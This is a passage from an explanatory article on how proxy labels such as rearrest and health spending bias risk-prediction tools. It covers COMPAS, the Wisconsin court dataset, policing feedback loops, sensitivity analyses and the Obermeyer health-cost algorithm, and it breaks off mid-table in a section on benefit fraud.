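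Suppose a fairness rule changes the predicted reoffending rates for groups A and B from 28% and 20% to 24% each. If both groups really reoffend at 40%, the equal predictions describe the difference between them better, even though they will be less accurate when tested against the label. But if the recording rate s is 0.7 in both groups, the true rates are 40% and 28.6%, and the rule hides a real difference. Biased labels make the measured loss of accuracy from a fairness rule unreliable, but they don't show that the true loss is zero.

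The article also says that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. This is fair for most drug offences. For violent crimes, victims' descriptions provide some independent, if imperfect, evidence, and they roughly match arrest data on the racial make-up of offenders. Statistical tests that use only recorded outcomes can't settle the dispute either. This includes the test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, which starts by accepting rearrest as a permissible target.

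### When an extra predictor makes predictions worse

Model builders often include every predictor they have, expecting the useless ones to have little effect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this the "kitchen sink" approach and show, with neighbourhood as their main example, that it can fail when the label is a proxy.

Two people might each be arrested twice in a year, one where police catch half of all offences and the other where they catch a tenth. At those rates, two arrests correspond to about four offences for the first person and 20 for the second. But someone unlucky can be arrested twice after only two or three offences, so a good estimate is closer to the average.

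Suppose people in both neighbourhoods commit two offences a year on average, and individual rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1. If d is the chance of arrest per offence, someone with k arrests last year is expected to commit (2 + k) / (1 + d) offences next year.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrest per offence | 50% | 10% |
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
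| Expected offences next year | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Expected arrests next year | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The person in the heavily policed area is likely to commit fewer offences than the other person but to have more arrests. A model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will rate this person as the higher risk, which is correct for arrests but the wrong way round for offending. A model without that input will rate the two equally, which is a smaller error about offending.

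Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general condition under which leaving out a predictor improves predictions of the true outcome. Leaving it out helps if, among people who are alike on all the other predictors, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the other way round. It also helps if the predictor's average correlation with the true outcome among such people is zero. The result assumes that the predictor has a linear effect on the model's predictions and that error is measured as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome.

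Including a predictor does harm if its weights for arrests and offending have opposite signs, but it can also do harm when the signs match. Let c be the predictor's weight in a model of arrests, and b the weight that would be right for offending. If the model includes the predictor, its weight is off by c − b. Leaving the predictor out is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, which is off by b. If both weights are positive, including the predictor does harm whenever c is more than twice b.

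Suppose that living in a heavily policed area goes with a 10-point higher chance of arrest but only a 4-point higher chance of offending, other things being equal. A model trained on arrests would overstate the difference in offending between areas by six points if it included neighbourhood, and understate it by four if it didn't. Leaving neighbourhood out therefore gives the smaller error, even though it does help predict offending in this example.

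The researchers illustrate their result with a simulation and give its equations in a preprint of the same title (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023). Neighbourhood and behaviour both affect arrests in each of two periods, and behaviour is correlated across the periods. With the settings they chose, the signs are opposite only if the correlation between neighbourhood and behaviour is below about 0.09. But working through the equations shows that leaving out neighbourhood is better up to a correlation of about 0.38. The opposite-signs test would therefore miss many cases in which including the predictor does harm.

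Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in the preprint that extra predictors are safe if the label's errors are random noise, unrelated to any of the predictors. Extra predictors are also safe if the records miss the same share of reoffenders everywhere and contain no false positives. In that case c equals s × b, which can't be more than twice b.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict real rearrests. One used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district.

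Nobody knew which of these people had reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending. They gave each person a chance of reoffending based on age, past arrests and a number, ρ, for the effect of the district. For many values of ρ, they measured how often each model scored a simulated reoffender above a simulated non-reoffender. The simpler model did better when ρ was negative, meaning that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere. The fuller model did better once ρ was far enough above zero.

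This doesn't show that neighbourhood makes real recidivism tools worse, because the true value of ρ is unknown. It would be negative if extra police mainly mean more arrests for the same conduct, and positive if police go where people reoffend more often. The simulation also takes the effects of age and past arrests from a model of rearrest, so it assumes the records are right about those two predictors. In the same paper, the researchers also ran a test on health data, where they had a measure of the true outcome, and the simpler model did better.

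Someone building a risk model has to justify each predictor based on how the records were produced. Leaving out neighbourhood does not fully remove its influence, because a person's number of past arrests still depends on how heavily police patrolled the places where they spent time.

### Patrols that follow predictions

Unequal recording can sustain itself if police use recorded crime to decide where to patrol. More officers in a district find more offences there, and the new records seem to justify sending more officers. Singh and Castillo hoped to weaken this feedback loop by basing their label on convictions.

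Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and 60% of patrols go to district A. If police find offences in proportion to the number of patrols, they might record 30 in A and 20 in B. The table shows district A's share of the next month's patrols under three allocation rules.

| Month | Patrols follow recorded crime | Patrols follow the square of recorded crime | Patrols follow recorded crime, including 40 victim reports per district |
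|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 54% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 51% |
| 4 | 60% | 96% | 51% |

Under the first rule, the original imbalance persists even though the districts have the same amount of crime. The second rule favours the district with more recorded crime more strongly than the first does, so the imbalance grows until almost every patrol is in district A. By month 4, police record 48% of the offences in A and 2% of those in B. People from the two districts who offend equally often would then have very different chances of getting label 1.

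The third rule shrinks the imbalance by adding crimes that victims report whether or not an officer is nearby. Feedback is therefore a bigger worry for drug arrests than for burglaries or assaults. But victim reports correct the imbalance only if people in both districts are equally willing to call the police.

The research on this mechanism is mostly about predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. Zilka and colleagues cite three studies, by Lum and Isaac, Ensign and colleagues, and Akpinar and colleagues, to show how differences in reporting and discovery can lead to feedback loops. Measuring the size of a loop in a working police force is harder than showing that one can arise, because researchers would need to measure crime before and after the police started using the predictions, with data that doesn't depend on patrols, such as the phone data in the speeding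 study.

A recidivism tool can create a feedback loop even without patrols. If a person's high score leads to closer supervision, officers will see more of what that person does and record more violations. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that prediction tools in general change decisions and outcomes once an organisation uses them, and that records of past decisions feed into later models.

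The loop also requires people to act on the scores, which they don't always do. Zilka and colleagues mention a study of Virginia, where judges' adoption of a risk tool led to no change in incarceration or crime rates. If scores barely affect judges' decisions, they can't affect the next set of labels much. A county that automatically assigns drug tests or home visits by score is more likely to have the problem, and it could check by giving a random sample of low-scoring people the same tests and visits as high-scoring people.

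## Checking how far results depend on the label

Researchers can't look up who really reoffended, but they can repeat an analysis with different labels to see how much the result changes. The choice of label matters less if the finding holds under every reasonable one. Otherwise, readers need to know which label produced the finding.

### Rebuilding the label under other rules

The simplest check is to rebuild the label under a different rule and repeat the analysis. The WCLD file already contains two labels, so users can start with those. Ash and colleagues trained the same models on each and found no notable difference in performance. The table shows the results for XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees.

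| | 180-day label | Extended label |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 42.2% | 41.7% |
| AUC | 0.704 | 0.702 |
| False positive rate | 22.4% | 21.8% |
| False negative rate | 50.1% | 51.4% |
| Black–white gap in base rate | 6.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Black–white gap in false positive rate | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks people. If we pick one person with label 1 and one with label 0 at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gives the person with label 1 the higher score. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

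The results depended much more on the model than on the label. Replacing XGBoost with logistic regression raised the false negative rate by 13 percentage points, about ten times as much as switching labels did.

Two labels can have similar base rates and still differ for many individuals. Suppose each label is 1 for 42 out of 100 people, but only 30 people have a 1 under both. The labels then differ for 24 people.

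A cross-table would show this. For WCLD, the published totals nearly determine one, because a longer window can turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. In the table below, x is the unknown number of cases that change from 0 to 1. The table is based on the assumption that everyone above a cutoff has a missing label.

| | Extended label 1 | Extended label 0 | Extended label missing |
|---|---|---|---|
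| 180-day label 1 | 573,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 180-day label 0 | x | 785,000 − x | 0 |
| 180-day label missing | 13,500 − x | 36,000 + x | 70,000 |

Since x can't exceed 13,500, the labels agree on at least 99% of the cases that have both. But much of this agreement is automatic, because anyone without a custodial sentence has the same window under both rules.

The comparison provides very little information about the 49,600 cases with sentences between 180 days and two years, which have only an extended label. They make up 3.5% of the cases with that label, so if a model correctly predicted 66% of the other cases but only 50% of these, its overall accuracy would fall by about half a percentage point. Many of these defendants faced serious charges. If all 49,600 are felony cases, they are about a tenth of the felonies in the dataset.

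It would be more informative to train a model on the 180-day label and compare its predictions for these cases with their extended labels. At most 27% of these cases have label 1, compared with 42% of the training cases, so the model may well overstate their risk.

Researchers with the original court records could try more variants, such as a 90-day cutoff, a three-year window or charges instead of convictions. They should change one rule at a time so that the cause of any difference is clear. They should also list the variants before seeing any results, or they may be tempted to report whichever label gives the neatest answer.

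### Bounding the missing outcomes

A base rate that leaves out cases with missing labels applies to everyone only if those cases resemble the rest. To see how much this could matter, a researcher can calculate the base rate with every missing label set to 0, then again with every missing label set to 1.

Under the 180-day rule, 12.86% of Black defendants' cases have no label, and 46.43% of the labeled cases have label 1. If all the missing labels were 0, the share of all cases with label 1 would be 46.43% × (1 − 0.1286) = 40.5%. If they were all 1, it would be 40.5% + 12.9% = 53.3%. The table gives the same calculation for white defendants and for the extended label.

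| | Observed rate | All missing labels are 0 | All missing labels are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 180-day label | 46.4% | 40.5% | 53.3% |
| White, 180-day label | 40.3% | 37.6% | 44.3% |
| Black, extended label | 45.3% | 41.6% | 49.8% |
| White, extended label | 40.0% | 38.5% | 42.2% |

The smallest possible gap between the groups is the lowest Black rate minus the highest white rate, and the largest is the highest Black rate minus the lowest white rate. Using unrounded rates, the observed 180-day gap is 6.1 points and the possible range is −3.9 to +15.7. For the extended label, the observed gap is 5.4 points and the range is −0.6 to +11.4. Each range is as wide as the sum of the two groups' missing shares, so collecting more cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow it.

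The extremes are very unlikely. The gap would be −3.9 points only if every white defendant without a label reoffended and no Black defendant without one did. It would be 2.8 points if no one without a label in either group reoffended, and 9.0 points if everyone did. The gap would disappear only if the reoffending rate among people without labels were at least 42 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants.

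The extended label gives some evidence about the missing outcomes. Among cases with an extended label but no 180-day label, at most about 25% of Black defendants' cases and 28% of white defendants' cases have label 1. If these are also the maximum rates for people with sentences over two years, who have no label under either rule, the 180-day gap must be between 0.9 and 6.0 points. Black defendants would then have the higher recorded rate whatever the missing labels are, but the observed gap of 6.1 points would be an overestimate.

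Before using such bounds, a researcher has to decide what the missing value stands for. It could be whether the court records show a new case within two years of judgment. Most people with long prison sentences would then have a 0, for no new case, and Ash and colleagues could fill in the values from their own files. Or it could be what the person would have done if free for two years, which isn't in any file.

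### Testing a score against an outcome it shouldn't predict

Even with a good label, a model may not have learned what its builder intended. Recidivism models rely heavily on age, so a risk score might do little more than pick out young people. Amanda Coston, a statistician at Berkeley, designed a test for this problem in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The test compares how well a score predicts an acceptable outcome with how well it predicts an "impermissible" one.

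Coston applied it to COMPAS, with rearrest within two years as the acceptable outcome and being under 25 as the impermissible one. The test has four steps:

1. Use a separate group of people to convert each COMPAS score into two probabilities, one of rearrest and one of being under 25.
2. Measure how wrong each probability was for each person. One option is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 or 0).
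3. Subtract the error for rearrest from the error for age. A positive result means that the score did better on rearrest.
4. Rank these differences by size and test whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.

Suppose a 40-year-old man's score converts to a 65% chance of rearrest and a 30% chance of being under 25, and police rearrest him. The squared error is 0.35² = 0.12 for rearrest and 0.30² = 0.09 for age. Subtracting the rearrest error from the age error gives −0.03, so the score was slightly more accurate about this man's age group than about his rearrest.

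A score passes if the data give strong evidence that it predicts rearrest better. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

COMPAS failed the test for age, with a p-value of almost 1. It also narrowly failed when Coston used being Black as the impermissible outcome. The p-value was 0.0255 and had to be below 0.025, because the two tests shared a 5% allowance for error. If Coston had tested only race, the threshold would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed. A result this close could also depend on whether the data include the surplus reoffenders that Barenstein found in ProPublica's file.

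The age result is less damning than it looks, because rare outcomes are easier to predict by this measure. Coston's figures imply that about 21% of the people were under 25, while the rearrest rate in ProPublica's file is 45%. Giving everyone a 21% chance of being under 25 would produce an average error of 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.17, while giving everyone a 45% chance of rearrest would produce one of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25. A useless score that rated everyone the same would therefore seem to predict age better than rearrest. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to keep base rates from distorting the comparison, but this doesn't remove the rarer outcome's advantage.

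The comparison with race is fairer, since about half of the people in the data are Black. AUC doesn't favour rare outcomes either. It is 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. COMPAS therefore separates people under 25 from older people almost as well as it separates people who were rearrested from those who weren't. Even a valid score would likely overlap somewhat with age, because young people reoffend more often.

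Passing the test wouldn't show that rearrest is a good proxy. A score could pass easily by mostly tracking where police patrol, since patrols help predict arrests. Coston also points out that the COMPAS data leave out people who stayed in detention, although courts would use the score on them too.

The paper includes a version of the test that allows several acceptable outcomes and ranks the errors within each person. A WCLD user could enter both recidivism labels and see whether a model predicts them better than it predicts race or age. The problem with rare outcomes would remain.

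### How much label error would overturn a finding

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers assume a given amount of label error and work out how much the results could change. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). They considered "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended but have label 0. To keep the main analysis simple, they assumed that nobody was wrongly labelled 1 and that all hidden recidivists were white.

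In a group of 1,000 white defendants with roughly the rates in ProPublica's file, 394 would have label 1 and 606 would have label 0. COMPAS would have marked 206 of the 394 and 142 of the 606 as high risk. If 120 of the 606 had in fact reoffended without it appearing in the records, the white reoffending rate would equal the recorded Black rate. The results would then depend on how COMPAS had scored those 120.

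| | Recorded labels | All 120 marked high risk | All 120 marked low risk | Same mix of scores as recorded reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5% | 29% | 16% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% | 60% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 94% | 59% | 77% |

For Black defendants, the recorded false positive rate is 45%, the false negative rate is 28% and the positive predictive value is 63%. For white defendants, the false positive rate can't rise above 29% and the false negative rate can't fall below 37%. ProPublica's main finding, that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes for the two groups, therefore holds even with this amount of error. Northpointe's reply that a high score means about the same for both groups is much less certain, since the positive predictive value for white defendants could be anywhere from 59% to 94%.

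Very small label errors can change whether a tool appears calibrated. COMPAS passed a standard test of whether Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate. But Fogliato and colleagues calculated that it would fail if just 20 white defendants, all with a score of 8, were hidden recidivists, meaning they reoffended but the data didn't show it. When they capped the share of reoffenders who could be hidden at each score, it took 30. Hidden recidivists also make AUC uncertain. If 12% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84, compared with 0.69 on the recorded labels.

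The researchers also built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records that seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk of reoffending. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped detection while all Black reoffenders had been caught, the apparent bias could have come entirely from the labels. Adjusting the tool to remove that bias might then make its predictions of actual offending worse.

These results depend on which group is assumed to contain the hidden recidivists. Extra hidden recidivists among white defendants are plausible for drug offences, but the arrest data suggest the opposite for robbery and assault. A researcher studying violent recidivism should therefore also add hidden recidivists to the Black group. The paper's supplement extends the method to errors in both groups.

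Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, turned this kind of analysis into general software. The user draws a causal graph of how the errors arise and sets a maximum share of wrong labels. The program searches for the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure that fit the data. It reproduced the earlier COMPAS bounds and can also handle false 1s, people missing from the data, or several of these problems at once.

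Adding an assumption can narrow the bounds a great deal. The last column of the table shows the result of assuming that every reoffender in a group has the same chance of being caught. The recorded reoffenders are then a random sample of all reoffenders in the group, so the recorded false negative rate is correct. But the assumption is doubtful, because frequent offenders are more likely both to get caught and to have high scores. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security. They recommend running the analysis with few assumptions first, then adding others to see which affect the result most.

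They also compared fairness measures across 14 datasets. Comparisons of positive predictive values were the least robust, and comparisons of false positive and false negative rates were somewhat more robust. Demographic parity, which compares only how often a model flags each group, was the most robust. Because it doesn't use the label, wrong labels can't affect it, but it also can't show whether the flags are correct.

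### Correcting a model for label errors

A researcher who knows how often the label is wrong can correct the model itself. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that uses the recording formula from the previous section, where s is the chance that a reoffender is recorded and f is the chance that anyone else is. The method allows s and f to differ for each decision, which suits recidivism because closer supervision raises s.

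Finding s and f is difficult. Guerdan and colleagues estimate them from "anchors", which are assumptions about the true risk of certain people. If someone in the data has no chance of reoffending, the lowest recorded rate must equal f. If someone is certain to reoffend, the highest recorded rate must equal s. Knowing the true average rate can replace either assumption.

Suppose the recorded rate is 2% for the safest people and 70% for the riskiest. With both anchors, f is 2% and s is 70%. A group with a recorded rate of 36% then has a true rate of (36 − 2) / (70 − 2) = 50%. But if the riskiest people really have an 85% chance of reoffending, s must be 82%, and the group's true rate is only (36 − 2) / (82 − 2) = 42.5%.

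Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which the anchors were exactly right. When the proxy missed 40% of true cases and had no false positives, an uncorrected model was right 51% of the time. Correction raised this to 69% with estimated error rates and 74% with the true ones. When the proxy was wrong 20% of the time in both directions, the uncorrected model was right 75% of the time, and correction with estimated rates lowered this to 67%.

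They then added artificial errors to real health and employment data in which nobody was certain to have the outcome. The method did poorly whenever it relied on the assumption that someone was certain to have it. It did well when the researchers instead assumed that someone had no risk of the outcome and supplied the true average rate.

Nobody knows the true average rate of recidivism. The method also assumes that s and f are the same for everyone who received the same decision, which is hard to believe because arrest rates differ between cities. Until better estimates exist, reporting results for a range of error rates is safer than publishing a single corrected score.

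### What another researcher needs to know

All these checks are easier if the dataset's documentation states exactly how the builder made the label. The WCLD paper and its datasheet describe the label's weaknesses more openly than most, but leave several of the labeling rules unclear.

| What the documentation should state | What it states for WCLD |
|---|---|
| How far a new case must go to count | Mentions convictions but gives no explicit rule |
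| Which date must fall within the window | Unclear |
| How the builder treated unfinished windows | Clear for the 180-day label only |
| Which kinds of custody the sentence length includes | Mentions jail and houses of correction, not prison |
| What label reoffenders above a cutoff get | Ambiguous |
| How records are matched, and how often the match is wrong | Gives the rule but no error rate |
| How many cases each exclusion removed | Gives few counts |

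The last row matters because Ash and colleagues started with about 2.5 million criminal records and published fewer than 1.5 million. They explain why they removed cases, but for most exclusions they don't say how many they removed.

Publishing the code would settle most of these questions, but another researcher would still need the court data to run it. Ash and colleagues paid $12,500 for a year's access, and a new download wouldn't match theirs exactly because the courts can correct or remove records.

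If the public file included the number of days from judgment to the next case and to the next conviction, users could run more checks by building labels with different windows. However, someone could also compare these intervals with the public court website and work out who the defendants are.

WCLD also comes with two suggested splits for training and testing. One divides the data by case, so the same person can appear in both parts, while the other keeps each defendant in only one part. Comparisons of labels should use the same split throughout, because differences between the test sets could otherwise be mistaken for differences between the labels.

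### Recidivism data as a benchmark

Many researchers use COMPAS data only to compare algorithms. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that pretrial risk datasets are a poor fit for this purpose, and not only because of the label. Recorded race is usually an official's observation rather than the person's own report, and criminal history comes from arrests and convictions that may reflect racial bias. Courts also differ in how they use risk scores, so a fairer prediction need not lead to a fairer outcome. Halving the racial gap in error rates on COMPAS therefore doesn't show that a method would help any defendant.

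*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts these concerns but still uses COMPAS, because it improves on an earlier method that was tested on the same data. It presents the results only as a technical comparison and notes the lack of reliable ground truth. This use is fair because the comparison is only meant to show whether one calculation improves on another. It would be harder to justify ranking ten fairness methods on COMPAS and recommending the top-ranked one to a court.

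COMPAS is also a weak benchmark for methods meant to correct biased labels, because biased labels have little effect on its racial gap and a method could appear to handle them well for that reason alone. When Ceccon and colleagues changed every favourable label for Black defendants in the training data to an unfavourable one, the racial gap in how often the model correctly classified non-reoffenders only changed from 17 percentage points to 15. The same change for women in an income dataset raised the corresponding gap from 8 points to 55. The other features in COMPAS are weak predictors of race, so the biased labels affected predictions for both groups. Ceccon and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets with different properties.

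### Training data under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk. Developers of these tools will soon be legally required to check their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. They will also have to state their assumptions about what the data measure, which for a recidivism tool should include the difference between a new conviction and a new offence.

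These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They will apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could make it easier to compare missing labels or error rates between ethnic groups, which a developer can't do without knowing who belongs to which group.

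The law doesn't specify how to look for bias. A developer might just count how many people from each group are in the data, which wouldn't reveal any bias in the labels.

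## How the problem compares with health costs and other proxies

A widely studied case of label bias comes from US health care, where researchers could compare the label with a more direct measure of the outcome.

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to help decide who should get them. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

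In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools. They had its scores, its inputs and the outcome its developer had trained it to predict, along with the records of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white, over about 100,000 patient-years, each consisting of one patient's data for one calendar year.

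The tool used the previous year's insurance claims to score patients, using data such as age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Clinic and laboratory measurements also showed that, among patients with the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

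Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap. They compared the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The gap came from the label, which was each patient's total medical costs for the year. The developer used costs as a proxy for health needs. The tool looked unbiased when measured against costs. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

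But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. The overall averages don't show this gap. Care for Black patients in the sample cost 12% more than care for white patients ($8,442 compared with $7,540), but Black patients also had 58% more active conditions (1.90 compared with 1.20).

Suppose care costs $2,500 a year per chronic condition for white patients and $2,000 for Black patients. A model that predicts costs perfectly will predict $10,000 for a white patient with four conditions and $8,000 for a Black patient with four. If the programme accepts everyone with a prediction of at least $10,000, a Black patient needs five conditions to qualify. Better cost predictions wouldn't help, since the model's predictions are already perfect.

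Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that patients also need transport, time off work and childcare to get to a doctor. Distrust and doctors' biases may matter too. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Black patients also had lower costs than white patients for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if they got treatment later.

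### Changing the label

The researchers trained three new models, changing only the label, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
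| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share, although all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. Switching labels changed little in the Wisconsin data, but that is not reassuring, because both labels come from the same court records and share most of their errors. In the health data, costs come from insurance claims and the health measures from medical records, so their errors could differ.

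The 26.7% is also a better guide to what a new label would achieve than the simulation's 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses from the year the tool was predicting, and those data would not exist when the prediction was made. It also swapped white patients only for Black ones, so a very sick white patient with a low score never got a place.

Doctors could correct the scores when they chose whom to enrol, but their review did little to make up for the label. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.83). Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

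### What happened to the tool

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped a future version of the product would use a better label.

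Their article didn't name the developer. Wyden (2024), chair of the US Senate Finance Committee, identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. The civil liberties group NYCLU identified the product as Impact Pro and reported that New York's Department of Financial Services was investigating it. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the state's regulators called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study.

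It is unclear whether Optum changed the label in the version it sells. Obermeyer testified at a Senate hearing in February 2024 that it was unclear whether the algorithm was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*. The written testimony, Obermeyer (2024), *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, states that many similar biased algorithms remained in use, and that many products that predict costs were presented as predicting health needs or risks.

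Another company, Milliman (2020), tested two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients and found no sign of racial bias, using a definition based on the 2019 study. This is some evidence that the problem doesn't affect every risk score, though Milliman had an interest in the result.

### Errors that cancel out on average

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the case in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential records. They converted the tool's scores into predicted numbers of chronic conditions. They then used a separate model to sort patients into five groups with similar medical histories, giving most weight to the facts that best predicted illness.

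The predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data, and too high for the four healthier groups. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall average prediction was 1.35 conditions, compared with 1.36 observed.

The score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. Based on the published figures, roughly 0.2 of this gap arose because 49% of Black patient-years, but only 33% of white ones, fell in the hypertension group, where the score was too low for both races. Most of the gap is therefore between Black and white patients in the same medical group.

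Adjusting for medical group would leave most of the racial gap in the health data. In Tennessee's arrest data, however, much of the gap came from differences between cities, so adjusting for place would remove much of it.

Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their label. Switching the label from costs to chronic conditions shrank the racial gap from about 0.60 conditions to 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the health model had no detectable gap by sex. A developer who checked the cost label only for racial bias would have missed the gap by sex. These results describe the synthetic data and may not hold exactly for the original patients.

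The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because a condition is recorded only if a doctor diagnoses it. Ceccon and colleagues note that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile is larger than the recorded gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions. Blood test results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only if someone ordered the test.

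### Health costs and recidivism side by side

Health cost labels and recidivism labels both record how institutions respond to a person. An insurer pays for treatment, or a police officer makes an arrest, and whoever builds the label uses that response as a proxy for the person's health or conduct.

| | Health costs | Recidivism labels |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | Need for care | New offences |
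| Recorded proxy | Medical spending | Arrests, charges, convictions or returns to prison |
| Typical errors | Low spending hides need | Unsolved crimes hide offending, and heavier policing adds recorded crime |
| Effect of a high score | Extra care | Detention, closer supervision or a harsher sentence |
| Independent evidence about the same person | Diagnoses and test results | Usually none |
| People whose outcomes the decision hides | Few | Those in custody |

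Low health spending makes Black patients look healthier than they are, while heavy policing can make Black people look more likely than others to commit drug offences. These errors can push scores in opposite directions, but both do harm because a high score leads to help in a hospital and restrictions in a court.

This contrast doesn't hold for robbery and assault, where Fogliato and colleagues found lower arrest rates for Black offenders. In the health data, the number of conditions and the measures of their severity all showed bias in the same direction, so a developer knew which way to correct the scores. For a label that counts any new arrest, the right direction for the correction depends on the mix of offences.

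Cost is also a defensible target, because care management programmes exist partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the developer's choice reasonable. Similarly, a county planning how many jail beds it needs has good reason to predict returns to custody. But a judge would be wrong to read that prediction as the chance of a new crime.

The greatest difference is how researchers can check the label. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with diagnoses and blood tests for the same patients. Court files contain no undetected offences, so researchers have to rely on self-reports or victim surveys. Victims can describe an offender's apparent age or race, but researchers can't link that description to a particular defendant in a dataset. Victim surveys may therefore indicate that labels are wrong more often for one group, but not which labels are wrong. Modenesi and colleagues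 point out that checking a model against a recorded outcome can't reveal bias in that outcome, and their own analysis worked only because the data included a better outcome measure.

Court decisions also leave more outcomes unobserved than enrolment in the hospital's programme did. The hospital kept recording costs and illnesses whether or not a patient joined, and enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the observations. The programme might still have improved the health of people with high scores, so Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect. Court records have the selective labels problem for everyone a judge detains.

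In both settings, even a perfect label would not show whether an intervention would help a given person. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that a health system wants to know who will benefit most from the programme, but assumes that the people with the greatest needs will. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that accurate predictions often fail to improve people's outcomes. A judge who knew exactly who would reoffend still wouldn't know whether jail, treatment or supervision would prevent it.

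### Benefit fraud

Welfare agencies use algorithms to find fraudulent claims, but fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used whether a claim contained an inaccuracy as a simpler proxy. That label combines fraud with honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm made more errors for some groups than others, including groups defined by age and disability.

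In an invented example, two groups commit fraud equally often, but group A has to fill in a more complicated form.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
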